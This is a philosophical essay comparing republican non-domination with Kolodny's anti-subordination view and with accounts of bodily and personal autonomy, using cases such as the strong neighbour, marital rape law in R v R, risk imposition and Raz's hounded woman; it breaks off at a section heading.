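In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) distinguishes freedom as having no master from freedom as insulation from invasion, and remarks that a solitary hermit has both. He can therefore agree with republicans that the slave is unfree, but he thinks the reason is that another person is the slave's superior.

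### What puts one person beneath another

Kolodny argues that some familiar complaints are about neither danger nor missed benefits. His draft paper *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* describes a boss who has sufficient business reasons to dismiss an employee, but also sufficient reasons to keep him. The boss tells the employee that he will lose his job unless he washes the boss's car. This does not invade the employee's body or property, and it seems to leave him better off than dismissal would have, which the boss was entitled to choose. Yet the boss still wrongs him, and Kolodny thinks this is because the boss is using the power of his position for his own ends.

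Icardi sees what the boss said as an ordinary threat. Until the boss spoke, the employee could keep his job without washing the car. Kolodny worries that Icardi has misrepresented the example, and it does matter that the employee had no right to the job. But Pettit's definition of interference doesn't depend on what people have a right to. If the boss would otherwise have kept the employee on, a republican can say that the boss interfered with the employee's choice, so the example is less of a problem for republicans than Kolodny suggests.

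Kolodny describes subordination as a relationship between individual people in which one ranks above the other. The higher person may have more power, more authority, or more regard. Having authority means that people generally obey his commands, whether or not they ought to. Regard includes respect and courtesy, which he may receive without having done anything to merit them. Power includes more than the ability to injure, since a boss can also withhold things from his workers or control their working conditions.

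Only individual human beings can be superiors because ranking requires two things of the same kind. The draft asks what it would even mean to be the equal or the inferior of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble, and calls the idea a "category mistake". If a family owns a slave together, the slave is subordinate to each member of the family, but not to the family as a further party. In the same way, citizens can be subordinate to the people who run a state but not to the state itself. Pettit regards this as a real difference between the two theories, because he thinks a state or a company can dominate people. (It also makes it doubtful that a machine could be anyone's superior.)

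Many unequal relationships are harmless, and Kolodny attributes this to what he calls *tempering factors*. Passengers have to do what flight attendants tell them, but only on the plane. Teachers can tell students what to read, but not whom to marry. An inequality is also less objectionable if it is brief, if the weaker person can easily leave, or if the two people are equals in some deeper way. A master's power over his slave has none of these limits.

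The surgeon's power has most of these features. For an hour her patient is helpless and cannot leave, but her power ends when he wakes up, covers only what he agreed to, and would not have existed if he had refused the operation. Kolodny adds conditions for people who hold an office, which seem to fit surgeons too. The office must exist for reasons other than the holder's own interests, and the holder must use no more discretion than those reasons require. Suppose two incisions would be equally good for the patient, and the surgeon picks one to win a bet with a colleague. The patient is no worse off medically, but for a moment the surgeon has treated her power over his body as hers to use as she likes.

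The strong neighbour is harder to place, because he has more power over the woman next door than she has over him, and they meet often, so he could count as her superior. But the same laws bind them both, he can't give her orders, and nobody on the street thinks more of him for being able to break her arm. These facts probably temper his power enough that he isn't her superior. Kolodny can therefore explain why a strong neighbour is so different from a master without estimating how likely either man is to attack.

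The explanation depends on hierarchy being bad in itself, and Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, questions whether Kolodny adequately explains why it is. Kolodny suggests that our dislike of subordination is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by language and self-consciousness. That might explain where the feeling comes from, but it could still be a prejudice. Republicans have a similar difficulty, though. When asked why it is bad to depend on a master who will certainly never interfere, they too eventually have to say that it just is.

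### Can people be subordinate without knowing it?

One difference between domination and subordination, according to Pettit (2026), is that people can live under domination for years without noticing, whereas subordination is "essentially subjective". In Kolodny's book, the greater power of one character, Hyman, subordinates another, Loman, only if Hyman exercises or endorses it, or Loman submits to it. Pettit takes this to mean that Loman, at least, must be aware of the power.

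Pettit draws some awkward conclusions from this. If Torvald, the husband in *A Doll's House*, is entirely well disposed towards Nora and perhaps even regrets his legal power over her, she is no longer subordinate to him, though the law hasn't changed. Loman could also escape subordination by becoming defiant or indifferent, and would have only himself to blame if he didn't. Pettit concludes that Kolodny's ideal gives people a much weaker reason to change the law than the republican ideal does.

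Kolodny's own words don't fully support this reading. In the passage that Pettit quotes, Hyman endorses his power if he "welcomes it", deliberately exploits it, wants Loman to submit to it, or wants other people to think more highly of him because of it. Hyman could do most of this without Loman's knowledge, since only submission clearly depends on what Loman thinks. Pettit himself adds that the endorsement must register with Loman, and he inserts "presumably" when he says the same about exercising power.

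According to the workplace draft, subordination can consist in an inequality of power, even if nobody notices it. In *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Valliere cites *The Pecking Order* for the argument that people who discovered a previously unrecognised inferiority might still complain about the time before they knew. They would be complaining about unequal power, because nobody had yet looked down on them.

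On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, the tenant whose landlord secretly kept a key can't be subordinate to him until she finds out about it. On Kolodny's own conditions, she may already be subordinate if the landlord enjoys knowing that he could walk in. But if he wishes he had never kept the key and hasn't returned it only because he is embarrassed, those conditions imply that she isn't subordinate, since he neither exercises nor endorses his power and she can't submit to a power she doesn't know about. Pettit would say that the landlord dominates her in both cases.

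Pettit is also too quick to say that either party can end the subordination alone. On his account, exercise, endorsement or submission is each enough for subordination, and submission includes feeling grateful that a power has gone unused. If Torvald regrets his power but Nora is grateful that he never uses it, she is still subordinate. If she stops being grateful but he starts giving orders, she is subordinate because he exercises his power. Both would have to change to end the subordination, and many people in Nora's position would find gratitude hard to avoid.

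Pettit's objection still holds in a case where a master hates his power and never uses it, and his slave feels neither fear nor gratitude. The master could kill the slave, but this power no longer subordinates the slave. Kolodny could answer that the slave is still beneath his master in other ways, because the law and the neighbours rank slaves below free men. That is a good answer about slavery, but it makes the slave's complaint about his rank in society rather than about what his master could do to his body.

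### Hierarchies without a master

Icardi thinks that Kolodny and the republicans are closer than either side admits. Like Simpson, Kolodny objects that the republican account makes domination inescapable. Icardi answers that Gädeke's version avoids this by counting only power that a society's norms support. Gädeke's version excludes a mugger's chance opportunity in an empty park, which Kolodny would also consider too brief to matter much. Icardi suggests that domination in this sense looks very much like untempered subordination.

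Icardi also thinks Gädeke's account handles the case of unemployment better than Kolodny's. An unemployed person has a low place in society even though she has no employer above her. Gädeke can call this systemic domination, but Kolodny's account seems to require a particular superior for her to complain about.

Kolodny replies that Gädeke escapes his criticisms because her theory is a theory of inferiority. On his reading, she objects to one person's power over another only when it expresses a difference in status, which is his own view. His theory also covers people who have no particular master. Besides having power *over* Loman, Hyman can have more power *in comparison with* him, because he can get more from the other people around them. Kolodny imagines a society where many drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers and none to black ones. A driver who doesn't stop hasn't interfered with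 anyone's choice, but white hitchhikers still have more power to get a lift. Similarly, a low-caste person may have no master, but each member of a higher caste is their superior.

Icardi may be right that the two theories condemn most of the same societies, but Kolodny gives an example on which they differ. Suppose the law punishes and condemns assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, but both punishments deter attackers equally well. Black people are then as safe as white people, and nobody has gained any power over them, but the law still ranks them lower. Kolodny says that Gädeke's account misses this kind of hierarchy, and it is hard to see how any theory based on who can interfere with whom could explain what is wrong with it.

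The example shows that people can lose equal standing without becoming any easier to harm, but it doesn't show that a power to harm is objectionable only when it affects someone's standing. To test that claim, we need a case in which people can harm one another and are still equals.

### When everyone is equally dangerous

If two neighbours could each kill the other at any time, neither is subordinate to the other on Kolodny's theory. But Pettit's definition of domination doesn't require that the dominated person be unable to interfere in return. Taken literally, it implies that each neighbour dominates the other.

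The philosopher Andreas Schmidt accepted this result in a 2018 article on mutual domination and gun control. He argues that people with equal power can dominate each other, so republicans have a reason to restrict private guns even where everyone is equally well armed. This challenges the idea that guns make people free by making them equal. An armed woman may no longer be weaker than her neighbour, but each now depends on the other not to shoot.

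MacRae argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that republicans should make unequal power a separate requirement for domination, to avoid concluding that equals can dominate each other. If equals can, it no longer makes sense to say that domination denies people equal status or stops them from looking others in the eye. It also seems wrong to call it subjugation or servitude, because neither person serves the other. Republicans have used these descriptions to explain why domination is so bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, saying only that domination "typically" involves an imbalance of power.

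Pettit often writes as if he agreed with MacRae, for instance when he says that the law should reduce the "asymmetries of power" that make domination possible. But if he made inequality a requirement for domination, he would move closer to Kolodny, because a person could then escape domination without anyone else losing the power to hurt them.

Pettit might try to avoid the choice by arguing that neighbours with equal power control each other. He counts the prospect of punishment as an external check, and if each neighbour knew that the other would certainly hit back, neither could attack with impunity. This may hold for two boxers who meet face to face, but equal power doesn't always provide such a check. If both neighbours have guns, whoever shoots first may prevent any reply, and either could be shot while asleep.

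The case of the shipwrecked master and his slave gives MacRae some support. Suppose the slave finds a second gun and another spring, so the two men are equally dangerous and neither needs the other for water. It would be strange to call each man the other's master. The former slave no longer seems to have a master, even though the other man could still shoot him. But he might reasonably feel less safe than before if the other man was gentle when he had nothing to fear and is now nervous.

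The same thing happens on a larger scale if everyone on the strong neighbour's street becomes as dangerous as he is. Suppose he has ten neighbours, and at first none of them can kill him or each other. Then all eleven get guns. Alternatively, the police could protect the street so well that he can't kill anyone.

| | Cases of one person being able to kill another | Cases where only one of the two can kill |
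|---|---|---|
| One strong man | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone has a gun | 110 | 0 |
| The police restrain the strong man | 0 | 0 |

If equals can dominate each other, giving everyone a gun creates eleven times as many cases of domination. If domination requires unequal power, the guns remove every case, just as they remove any subordination that came from the strong man's greater power. The police would solve the problem on either view. Kolodny doesn't have to recommend guns, because people can still object separately to the danger of invasion. That danger may well have increased, since the woman next door is now within reach of ten people who could kill her instead of one.

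Suppose we knew that nobody on the armed street would ever shoot, and that the guns changed nobody's behavior. The woman is in no danger and is nobody's inferior. A republican who agrees with Schmidt has to say that ten people are still taking away her freedom, and that she is taking away theirs, but it is hard to see what she has lost. A slave whose master will certainly never hurt him is in no danger either, but it is much easier to say what is wrong with his situation, because he still has a master.

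## What does a right over one's own body protect against?

On the street where everyone has a gun and nobody will ever shoot, the woman next door is safe and nobody's inferior. Whether her neighbours' guns still take away some of her authority over her own body depends on what this authority protects her from. She may have a right against some of these but not others: a neighbour touching her without her consent, exposing her to a risk, threatening her, or merely being able to hurt her.

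### Touching people without harming them

John Stuart Mill thought that society should restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. This principle makes it hard to explain what is wrong with touching someone in a way that does no harm. *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), by Arthur Ripstein, a legal philosopher who works on Immanuel Kant, argues that liberals should give up Mill's principle for this kind of reason. Ripstein imagines a man who lets himself into your home while you are out and naps in your bed. He damages nothing, puts his own clean sheets over yours and wears a hairnet, and you never find out. You are no worse off, but he has wronged you by using your home for a purpose you hadn't agreed to.

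The example rests on Kant's idea that every person has one innate right, to be independent of other people's choices as far as everyone else can be too. On Ripstein's reading, you are independent if nobody else decides which purposes your body and belongings serve. Other people can ruin your plans without violating this right. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein, 2009) describes a collector who buys a rare stamp that others were saving up for. The collector doesn't violate their right, because the purchase uses nothing that belongs to them. The man in your bed does violate yours, because he uses something that belongs to you, even though he spoils none of your plans.

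If someone can wrong a homeowner by taking a harmless nap in the house uninvited, then someone can surely wrong a sleeping person by touching them without permission, even if the touch is harmless. Oberdiek (2024), in *The Trouble with Trespass*, argues that the legal wrong of trespassing on property is secondary to the wrong of battery, and that things should not have more protection than people. Some philosophers worry that comparing the body to property makes it one more possession, when a person's body is closer to being the person. Hasan (2023), in *The Body in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, accepts that having rights over one's body means treating it as something one has, but argues that this helps to make people one another's equals. The reason seems to be that if my body is mine in this sense, other people have to ask before they use it, no matter who they are.

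For decades, medical students at teaching hospitals in several countries learned to do pelvic examinations by practising on women anaesthetised for surgery. Many of these women had never been asked, or had only signed a general form that mentioned teaching. In 2024 the US health department told hospitals that they must get patients' consent to such examinations.

A careful student injures nobody, and the patient may wake up unaware that the examination happened. It may even help future patients, who need well-trained doctors. A defender of Mill can point to the distress of women who find out and the damage to everyone's trust in hospitals. But these women are upset about what students did while they were unconscious, and they had the same grounds for complaint before they knew. On Ripstein's account, this is because the students used the patient's body for a purpose that was not hers, even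 if it was a good one. Like Archard's swab from the sleeper's mouth, the examination overrides a person's bodily autonomy without harming her.

This view needs some exception for contact such as a tap on the shoulder or jostling on a crowded train. We could say that people accept such contact by going out in public, though that stretches the idea of consent. Still, this is a small problem compared with having to say that the students did nothing wrong as long as nobody found out.

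### Is a risk already a harm?

*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen, 2022) describes a woman who goes into her housemate's room and plays Russian roulette on her while she sleeps. She pulls the trigger once, no bullet fires, and she never does it again. The housemate is physically untouched, and if she never finds out, her life goes on as before. Almost everyone still thinks the shooter has done something seriously wrong. According to *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari, 2021), a popular explanation is that the risk was itself a harm.

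Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, defends this explanation, arguing that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so exposing them to one makes them worse off. Bowen replies that people want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid what the risks might lead to. A skier who hopes for snow and then never goes skiing gets no benefit from the snow. Similarly, the housemate wanted to avoid the risk so that she wouldn't be shot, and she wasn't. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, has since defended the view that unwanted risks can harm people, but concedes that this view is widely unpopular.

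*The Moral Significance of Risking* (Oberdiek, 2012) argues that risks can reduce a person's autonomy. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who happen to go another way. This is plausible for traps, but the sleeping housemate isn't choosing between paths, and Bowen finds it hard to name an option she lost. He adds that the account couldn't explain why it is wrong to play the same game on a baby, who has no autonomy yet. A drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian doesn't remove the option of walking on the pavement, and a review of Oberdiek's paper in the online law journal Jotwell (2013) objects that to say risk "limits" options is to speak "metaphorically twice over".

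Rowe argues in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that all such accounts fail because a probability can't do anything to anyone. In his example, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who hasn't noticed her. She believes one of its six chambers holds a live round, but the round is a blank. When she pulls the trigger, the one-in-six chance of killing him exists only in her mind.

Rowe then considers a risk that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Beth points a gun at Adam and connects it to a lottery machine with twenty balls, so that it will fire if number 13 comes up. Suppose someone who could predict the draw perfectly knew that 13 would not come up. Rowe argues that this person, acting for Adam, would pay nothing to remove the risk, so the risk can't have been harming Adam.

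Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers that if anyone could predict the draw perfectly, Adam was never at risk. If nobody could, there was a real chance that he would be shot, and such a chance can damage his interest in safety, much as a high temperature can make running unsafe. This deals with Rowe's example, but it seems strange for Adam's complaint to depend on how predictable lottery machines are.

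Bowen's argument is harder to answer. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and one person has a 0.5 chance of getting it and another a 0.25 chance. If risks are harmful in proportion to their size, the first person has already suffered 50 units and the second 25. If both then get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although the same thing has happened to both. Finkelstein avoids this by saying the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so that both end up with 100. But then the shock itself makes the first person only 50 units worse off and the second 75, which is just as odd.

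Imposing a risk can be wrong even if the risk is not a harm. Rowe thinks that Beth wrongs Adam when she fires the blank, although it could not have killed him. If he is right, the wrong can't be the chance of injury. It seems closer to what the medical students do, since Beth acts as if Adam's life were hers to gamble with. In the same way, the woman who plays roulette with her housemate violates the housemate's bodily autonomy without touching or harming her.

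Even careful drivers put pedestrians at some risk, so if all risks violated people's rights, hardly any action would be permissible. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two ways to avoid this conclusion. Perhaps only risks above some threshold violate a right, or perhaps people may sometimes infringe one another's rights as long as they pay compensation. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) doubted that there is any right against risk. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) argues that negligence law requires people to take care not to injure others, but does not separately require them to avoid creating risks.

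A careful driver isn't using pedestrians for anything, so it is reasonable to say he doesn't infringe their authority over their own bodies. The same is true of a neighbour who keeps a gun in a drawer. The gun may slightly raise the chance that somebody gets shot, which matters to people who measure freedom by how likely interference is, but its owner isn't gambling with anyone's life by leaving it there.

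### Threats, and the price of a broken arm

A robber who says "Your money or your life!" offers to sell his victim safety that is already hers. He is treating her body as his to dispose of, even if he never touches her. In *Forcible Crime*, Yaffe asks why the law classes harmless threats as force. He answers that an act can be forcible if it manifests a disposition to escalate when the victim puts up obstacles she is entitled to put up. The robber's victim is entitled to keep her purse, and he will shoot if she does. The strong neighbour could overcome a refusal just as easily, but he has no disposition to try.

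This account doesn't seem to cover a robber who is bluffing with an empty gun and would run away if his victim refused. Most people would still say that he had threatened her. She gives up her purse because he has led her to believe that he will kill her if she refuses, and perhaps that is enough to wrong her even if he isn't prepared to do it.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that fear helps to explain why some acts should be forbidden outright. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks why we shouldn't let people do as they like to one another, provided they fully compensate their victims. He thinks people would fear some injuries even if they knew they would be compensated. Suppose a town of 1,000 people allows any injury that is fully compensated, and each year ten people have an arm broken and are compensated for it. The other 990 may have spent the year dreading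 an attack, but nobody compensates them. Their fear comes from the town allowing such attacks, not from any particular attacker.

Rowe agrees that fear is a harm, but counts it as a further effect of knowing about a risk. On Nozick's argument, a permission to injure people therefore harms even those whom nobody attacks, by making them afraid. But the argument would give a town of unusually brave people no reason to change its rule, and it barely addresses things done to patients who never suspect them. Even the bravest resident of Nozick's town has no right to refuse to have her arm broken, though she has a right to payment if it is.

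### Claims and legal powers

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave a precise account of this difference in 1913. He noticed that lawyers used the word "right" for several things. A person has a *claim* against someone who owes her a duty, such as a duty not to break her arm. Someone who has no duty to refrain from an act has a *privilege*, or permission, to do it. A *legal power* is the ability to change people's claims and duties, as owners do when they sell a house. A person has an *immunity* against someone who lacks the legal power to change her claims.

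A legal power is different from a physical capacity. A burglar may be able to break into a house, but he can't make it his by announcing that it is. Likewise, the strong neighbour may be able to break the arm of the woman next door, but he can't cancel her claim that he not do so. She therefore has an immunity as well as a claim, and both would be the same if he were twice as strong. He violates the claim only if he breaks her arm. On this analysis, the mere capacity to injure someone doesn't violate her bodily autonomy.

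Ripstein finds a similar distinction in Kant's theory of property. If I stand in a spot, you can't stand there too, but you have no duty you didn't have before. If I make a piece of land my property, you have to keep off it even when I am away. Kant thought that no private person could impose such a duty on everyone else without public authority. Like someone standing in your way, a neighbour who lifts weights changes the world around you without changing what you are entitled to.

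Consent changes a person's claims over his body only as far as he chooses. When a patient agrees to have his appendix out, he uses his legal power to give the surgeon a privilege to operate. He keeps every other claim over his body while he is unconscious, even though he can't defend them. By contrast, a slave may be awake and stronger than his master, but he has no claim against a beating, and his master has the legal power to sell him to someone who will beat him.

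### The husband's permission

English law once gave husbands a permission of this kind. The judge Sir Matthew Hale wrote, in a book published posthumously in 1736, that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because by marrying him she had given herself up to him in a way "which she cannot retract". In Hohfeld's terms, she had lost both her claim against her husband and the legal power to regain it by refusing.

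The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of C.R. v. the United Kingdom* (1995) describes how long English law kept the rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. The Law Commission found no recorded prosecution of a husband for this before 1949. Judges then made more and more exceptions, such as when a court had ordered a separation or the couple had agreed to one. But the courts said that petitioning for divorce was not enough, and a wife living with her husband could not regain her legal right to refuse sex just by saying no.

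In November 1989, a man forced his way into the house of his wife's parents, three weeks after she had left him, and tried to rape her, squeezing her neck with both hands. His lawyers argued that the law did not recognise the rape of a wife. In *R v R* (1991), the House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously declared that husbands' exemption from the law of rape was no longer part of English law. Lord Keith wrote that marriage had become "a partnership of equals", and that no reasonable person could now accept that a wife consents once and for all to sex with her husband, whatever her health and however she happens to feel. The husband complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he had been punished for something that was not a crime when he did it, but the court found no violation.

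The husband's permission was narrower than a master's. Baron Hume, an old Scottish authority whom Lord Keith quotes, wrote that a husband could be guilty as an accessory to another man's rape of his wife. The husband therefore had a privilege but no legal power to extend it to anyone else, and his wife kept her claims against every other man.

Every husband had this permission, including those who would never have used it and those who had never heard of it. After the ruling, a gentle husband was as strong as before and just as unlikely to force his wife, and neither of them behaved any differently. But the law had previously let him decide whether her refusal counted, and now it counted whatever he thought. Until then, she had lacked full authority over her own body because he had this permission, even though he had never used it.

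The wife always had a moral right to refuse, which no law could remove, and this is why people could call the rule unjust while it was still in force. But authority also depends on what other people are bound to recognise. A ship's captain whose orders the crew may lawfully ignore has lost much of her authority, even if she deserves to be obeyed. The wife likewise had less authority over her body because the law did not treat her decision as final, even though her moral right was intact.

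Kolodny might say that the main trouble was the wife's inferior rank, and Lord Keith's remark about equals supports him. We can separate inferior rank from the loss of bodily autonomy by imagining a law that gives both spouses the same permission. Such a law would be fairer than Hale's because neither spouse would rank above the other. But husbands as well as wives would have no right to refuse, so both would lose their bodily autonomy.

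### A state too weak to enforce its laws

These cases suggest that a person can have bodily autonomy even if others are strong enough to harm her, but not if they are permitted to use that strength on her or could do so with impunity. Permission and impunity usually go together. But assailants would have impunity without permission in a country whose law forbids assault and whose government sincerely wants to prevent it but can no longer pay for police or courts.

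| | Does she or he have a legal claim against the act? | Could the stronger party authorise others to do it? | Would a court punish the stronger party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman beside the strong neighbour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wife living with her husband under Hale's rule | No | No | No |
| Slave whose master may beat him | No | Yes | No |
| The same woman and neighbour in the weak state | Yes | No | No |

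If someone's ability to harm you with impunity is enough to destroy your bodily autonomy, the woman and her neighbour both lost theirs the day the police went home. He is as gentle as ever, but he could harm her without being punished, and she could poison him without anyone investigating.

Some Kantians would accept a conclusion close to this. Gregory explains that, for Kant, the trouble with living without a state is that people are exposed to attack at any time, with no common law to prevent it, even if no one is actually attacking. Ripstein quotes Kant's remark that the defects of such a life remain "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". But Ripstein's argument there is about rights that people acquire, above all to property. A field becomes mine only if some public authority can make my claim to it binding on others. Kant thought that the right over one's own person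 was innate, so my right over my arm doesn't come from the state, though it may go unprotected if the state collapses.

The woman in the weak state also has more than the wife had. If her neighbour attacks her, she can call on other people to help her uphold the law, and if the courts reopen she can take him to court. Under Hale's rule, even a working court would have told the wife that no rape had taken place. It seems better to say that the woman in the weak state still has authority over her body, but it is badly protected.

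Impunity is different when officials could enforce a woman's refusal and regularly choose not to, because they are then giving men a permission that the written law denies them. The sexist society Gädeke describes has working courts that almost never convict rapists. If the English police had responded to *R v R* by ignoring every wife who reported her husband for rape, the ruling would have changed very little.

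In practice it can be hard to tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to enforce a right. A poor government that funds guards for banks but not rape investigations has chosen whose claims to enforce. And if nobody has punished an assault for fifty years, people may stop thinking the law forbids it. Under the proposal, long-standing, avoidable impunity must therefore count as a kind of permission, though there is no sharp point at which it starts to.

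A republican will say that this distinction is of little use to the woman, because she is at her neighbour's mercy whether her government is unable to protect her or merely indifferent. That is a good reason to think that a weak state leaves her less secure, and less free in Pettit's sense. But her neighbour still has no right to decide what happens to her body, and if he breaks her arm, he violates her authority over it, which everyone must respect.

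## Does living within reach of harm weaken a person's autonomy?

A woman whose government can't pay for police still has a right over her own body, but she may spend her evenings working out how to avoid the man next door. That would leave her less time and attention for the life she would rather lead. Her personal autonomy would then be at stake, because she would govern less of her life by her own reasons and values.

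Mary Wollstonecraft argued in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) that women were as capable as men of thinking for themselves, but that poor schooling and dependence on men kept many of them from learning to. On her view, dependence causes people to lose autonomy. Some philosophers today make the stronger claim that being in someone else's power is already a loss of autonomy, even for a person whose thoughts and plans it has never affected.

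### The man in the pit and the hounded woman

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that autonomous people partly shape their own lives through one decision after another. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that autonomy requires certain mental abilities, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He illustrates the need for options with two imaginary people.

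Raz argues that an autonomous life requires adequate options, which must be varied and include some that are not trivial. He imagines two people who lack such options and so are not autonomous. One is a man trapped for life in a pit, who has food but can decide nothing more important than when to sleep, wake and move around. The other is a woman on a desert island who is being hunted by a carnivorous animal. Her decisions matter a great deal, but they are all about staying alive.

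The woman's case shows that danger can ruin someone's autonomy even when no person is responsible for it. An animal can't dominate anyone in the republican sense, but avoiding it can take up her whole life. That is because it hunts her, not merely because it is able to kill her. Suppose the animal had no interest in eating people. If she knew this, she could plant a garden, but if she didn't, she would still spend her days hiding. And if she never learned that the animal was on the island, she would have all the options of someone who lived there alone.

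Under Raz's requirement of adequate options, an unused power therefore matters only if its holder would use it or if people change their lives because they fear it. His requirement of freedom from coercion and manipulation concerns other people more directly, and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that his account of coercion makes autonomy deeply relational. But a master who coerces or manipulates his slave is already using his power. A slave whose master never does either, and who has plenty of worthwhile things to do, seems to meet all three of Raz's requirements.

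How much fear a person can live with and still have enough options depends on what counts as enough. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that the standard for an adequate range of options is considerably more demanding than people usually suppose. If he is right, dangers much less dramatic than a hungry animal might leave someone without an adequate range.

### Is autonomy all in the mind?

Other philosophers look for autonomy in a person's own motives. Harry Frankfurt's best-known example is a drug addict who wishes he did not want the drug. When he takes it, he acts on a desire he rejects. On theories of this kind, roughly, people govern themselves when they act on desires they endorse, whatever other people could do to them. Gerald Dworkin wrote that an autonomous person could be "a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner". Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life*, classes Frankfurt's theory as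 purely nonsocial but points out that Dworkin's 1976 account also has social conditions.

The hounded woman is a difficult case for a theory that considers only motives. She wholeheartedly endorses her desire to stay alive and acts on it all day, but it would be strange to say that she governs her own life. A follower of Frankfurt could reply that she governs herself perfectly well in terrible circumstances. That may be true of each decision she makes, but it is much less true of her life as a whole.

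In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), Marina Oshana argues that people are autonomous only if they stand in certain relations to those around them, a requirement she thinks such theories also leave out. People need practical control over their daily lives, and they lack it if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if they are content and everybody leaves them alone. On Oshana's view, a young Black man lacks this control in a city where the police can stop and search people like him whenever they choose, even on days when no officer stops him.

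A society where nobody is at anyone else's mercy may be a good ideal, but John Christman argues in *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves* (2004) and in later work that it is a mistake to treat that ideal as part of what autonomy is. Suppose a woman has thought carefully about her marriage, knows the alternatives and wants to defer to her husband. She seems to be living by her own values. If we say she isn't autonomous, we are telling her that certain opportunities are good for her whatever she thinks of them.

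Oshana could answer that she is only describing what autonomy requires. To be autonomous, people need protection from others' power, but they might reasonably prefer a life with less autonomy and more of something else, and it doesn't follow that the state should stop them. Oshana accepts that her account is "perfectionist" in roughly the sense that it relies on a view about what is good for people, but she thinks other considerations can override our commitment to autonomy.

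This makes her view less bossy, but it doesn't show that she is right about the woman who defers to her husband. Philosophers who share many of Oshana's aims disagree about such cases. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* describes how Oshana and Andrea Westlund applied their theories of autonomy to the same woman living under the Taliban and reached conflicting conclusions. In Westlund's theory, autonomy depends on whether people are disposed to justify their attitudes to others who challenge them, which someone with very little power over her own life might still be willing to do. Khader (2020) gives another example, a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement. Some feminist philosophers regard this person as a model of autonomy, and others as a central example of its loss. Khader thinks these disagreements weaken the argument for including social conditions in the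 definition of autonomy, because that argument relies heavily on intuitions that feminists do not all share.

Part of the trouble may be that "autonomy" can describe either how someone has lived or how secure their position is. Suppose a widow runs a farm for thirty years. Her brother-in-law could have taken it from her at any time, but he never did, and she never found out that he could. We would naturally say that she ran the farm, since she chose the crops, hired the workers and decided when to retire. But her position was not secure. Oshana is right about her position, and Christman can say, without contradicting Oshana, that the widow governed her life.

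### Being hard to push around

Garnett proposes that autonomy consists entirely in security. People are autonomous to the extent that it is difficult for others to impose their will on them. On this view, someone who is easy to manipulate is not autonomous, even if that person happens never to meet a manipulator. Sources of security include legal protection, a sense of one's own worth and the ability to think critically about one's beliefs and desires.

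Like Pettit, Garnett cares about what would happen if other people tried to get their way, but his theory requires only enough resistance, not as much as possible. A stranger who could push you under a lorry therefore doesn't deprive you of autonomy. No single protection is essential either. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus had been a slave. A slave as indifferent to punishment as Stoics hoped to be might be very hard to coerce, even though the law gave him almost no protection. Garnett's theory can therefore count such a slave as autonomous, although republicans would call him completely unfree.

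Garnett also explains why some powerful people don't threaten our autonomy even when they change what we do. If you hire a hypnotist to help you stop smoking, her influence is not foreign to you, because you endorse it. It would become foreign if she secretly gave you a desire to buy her book. Similarly, the surgeon acts on a plan that her patient has accepted, and would impose her own will only if she departed from it.

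Garnett's most useful example here is a husband who flies into violent rages when he doesn't get what he wants. He isn't trying to control his wife, and hardly thinks about her, but her only reasonable choice is to keep him satisfied. Garnett says that the husband doesn't subject her to his will, since he has no such aim, but that she is still subject to it.

The wife and the hounded woman both organise their lives around something dangerous, but the hounded woman tries to stop the animal from getting what it wants, while the wife tries to give her husband what he wants. In Garnett's terms, only the wife is subject to another's will. The hounded woman's trouble, as Raz describes it, is that avoiding danger leaves her no room for anything else. People who live within reach of human violence can suffer either kind of loss, or both.

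### Avoiding strangers

Much of the evidence about such lives comes from surveys of women in the European Union. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published the first EU-wide survey of violence against women in 2014. It carried out a second with the EU's statistical office and the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE). Interviewers for the second survey spoke to 114,023 women in all 27 member states, according to EIGE's *EU gender-based violence survey*. The women were aged 18 to 74, and the interviews took place between September 2020 and March 2024. Agence Europe's *Women in EU experience violence in all aspects of their lives* reports that 30.7% of them had experienced physical violence, threats or sexual violence in their lifetime. On FRA's *EU gender-based violence survey* page, the agency's director, Sirpa Rautio, says that levels of violence are the same as in the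 2014 results, with about one woman in three affected.

These figures measure what people did to women, not what women gave up to avoid it, and either can happen without the other. A woman who never goes out after dark may escape attack because she stays at home, and a survey of violence would record that nothing had happened to her. A brave woman may be assaulted and change nothing about her life afterward.

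Small precautions can add up. Suppose a woman who is afraid of a dark street takes a longer way home five evenings a week, adding 15 minutes each time. Over a year she loses 65 hours. On Raz's view she probably still has an adequate range of options, since she can choose her work, friends and religion. If she also turns down a job with night shifts and gives up an evening class, her fear has begun to affect the larger choices that autonomy depends on.

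When a woman takes a longer way home to avoid men on the street, most of the men she avoids would never have touched her. She avoids them because she can't tell them apart from the few who would. A harmless man's strength can therefore help to keep her off the street, even though he will never use it to hurt anyone. But it has this effect only because other men have used theirs. If everyone knew that nobody ever attacked anyone, she would take the short way home even if men were just as strong.

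### Living with someone violent

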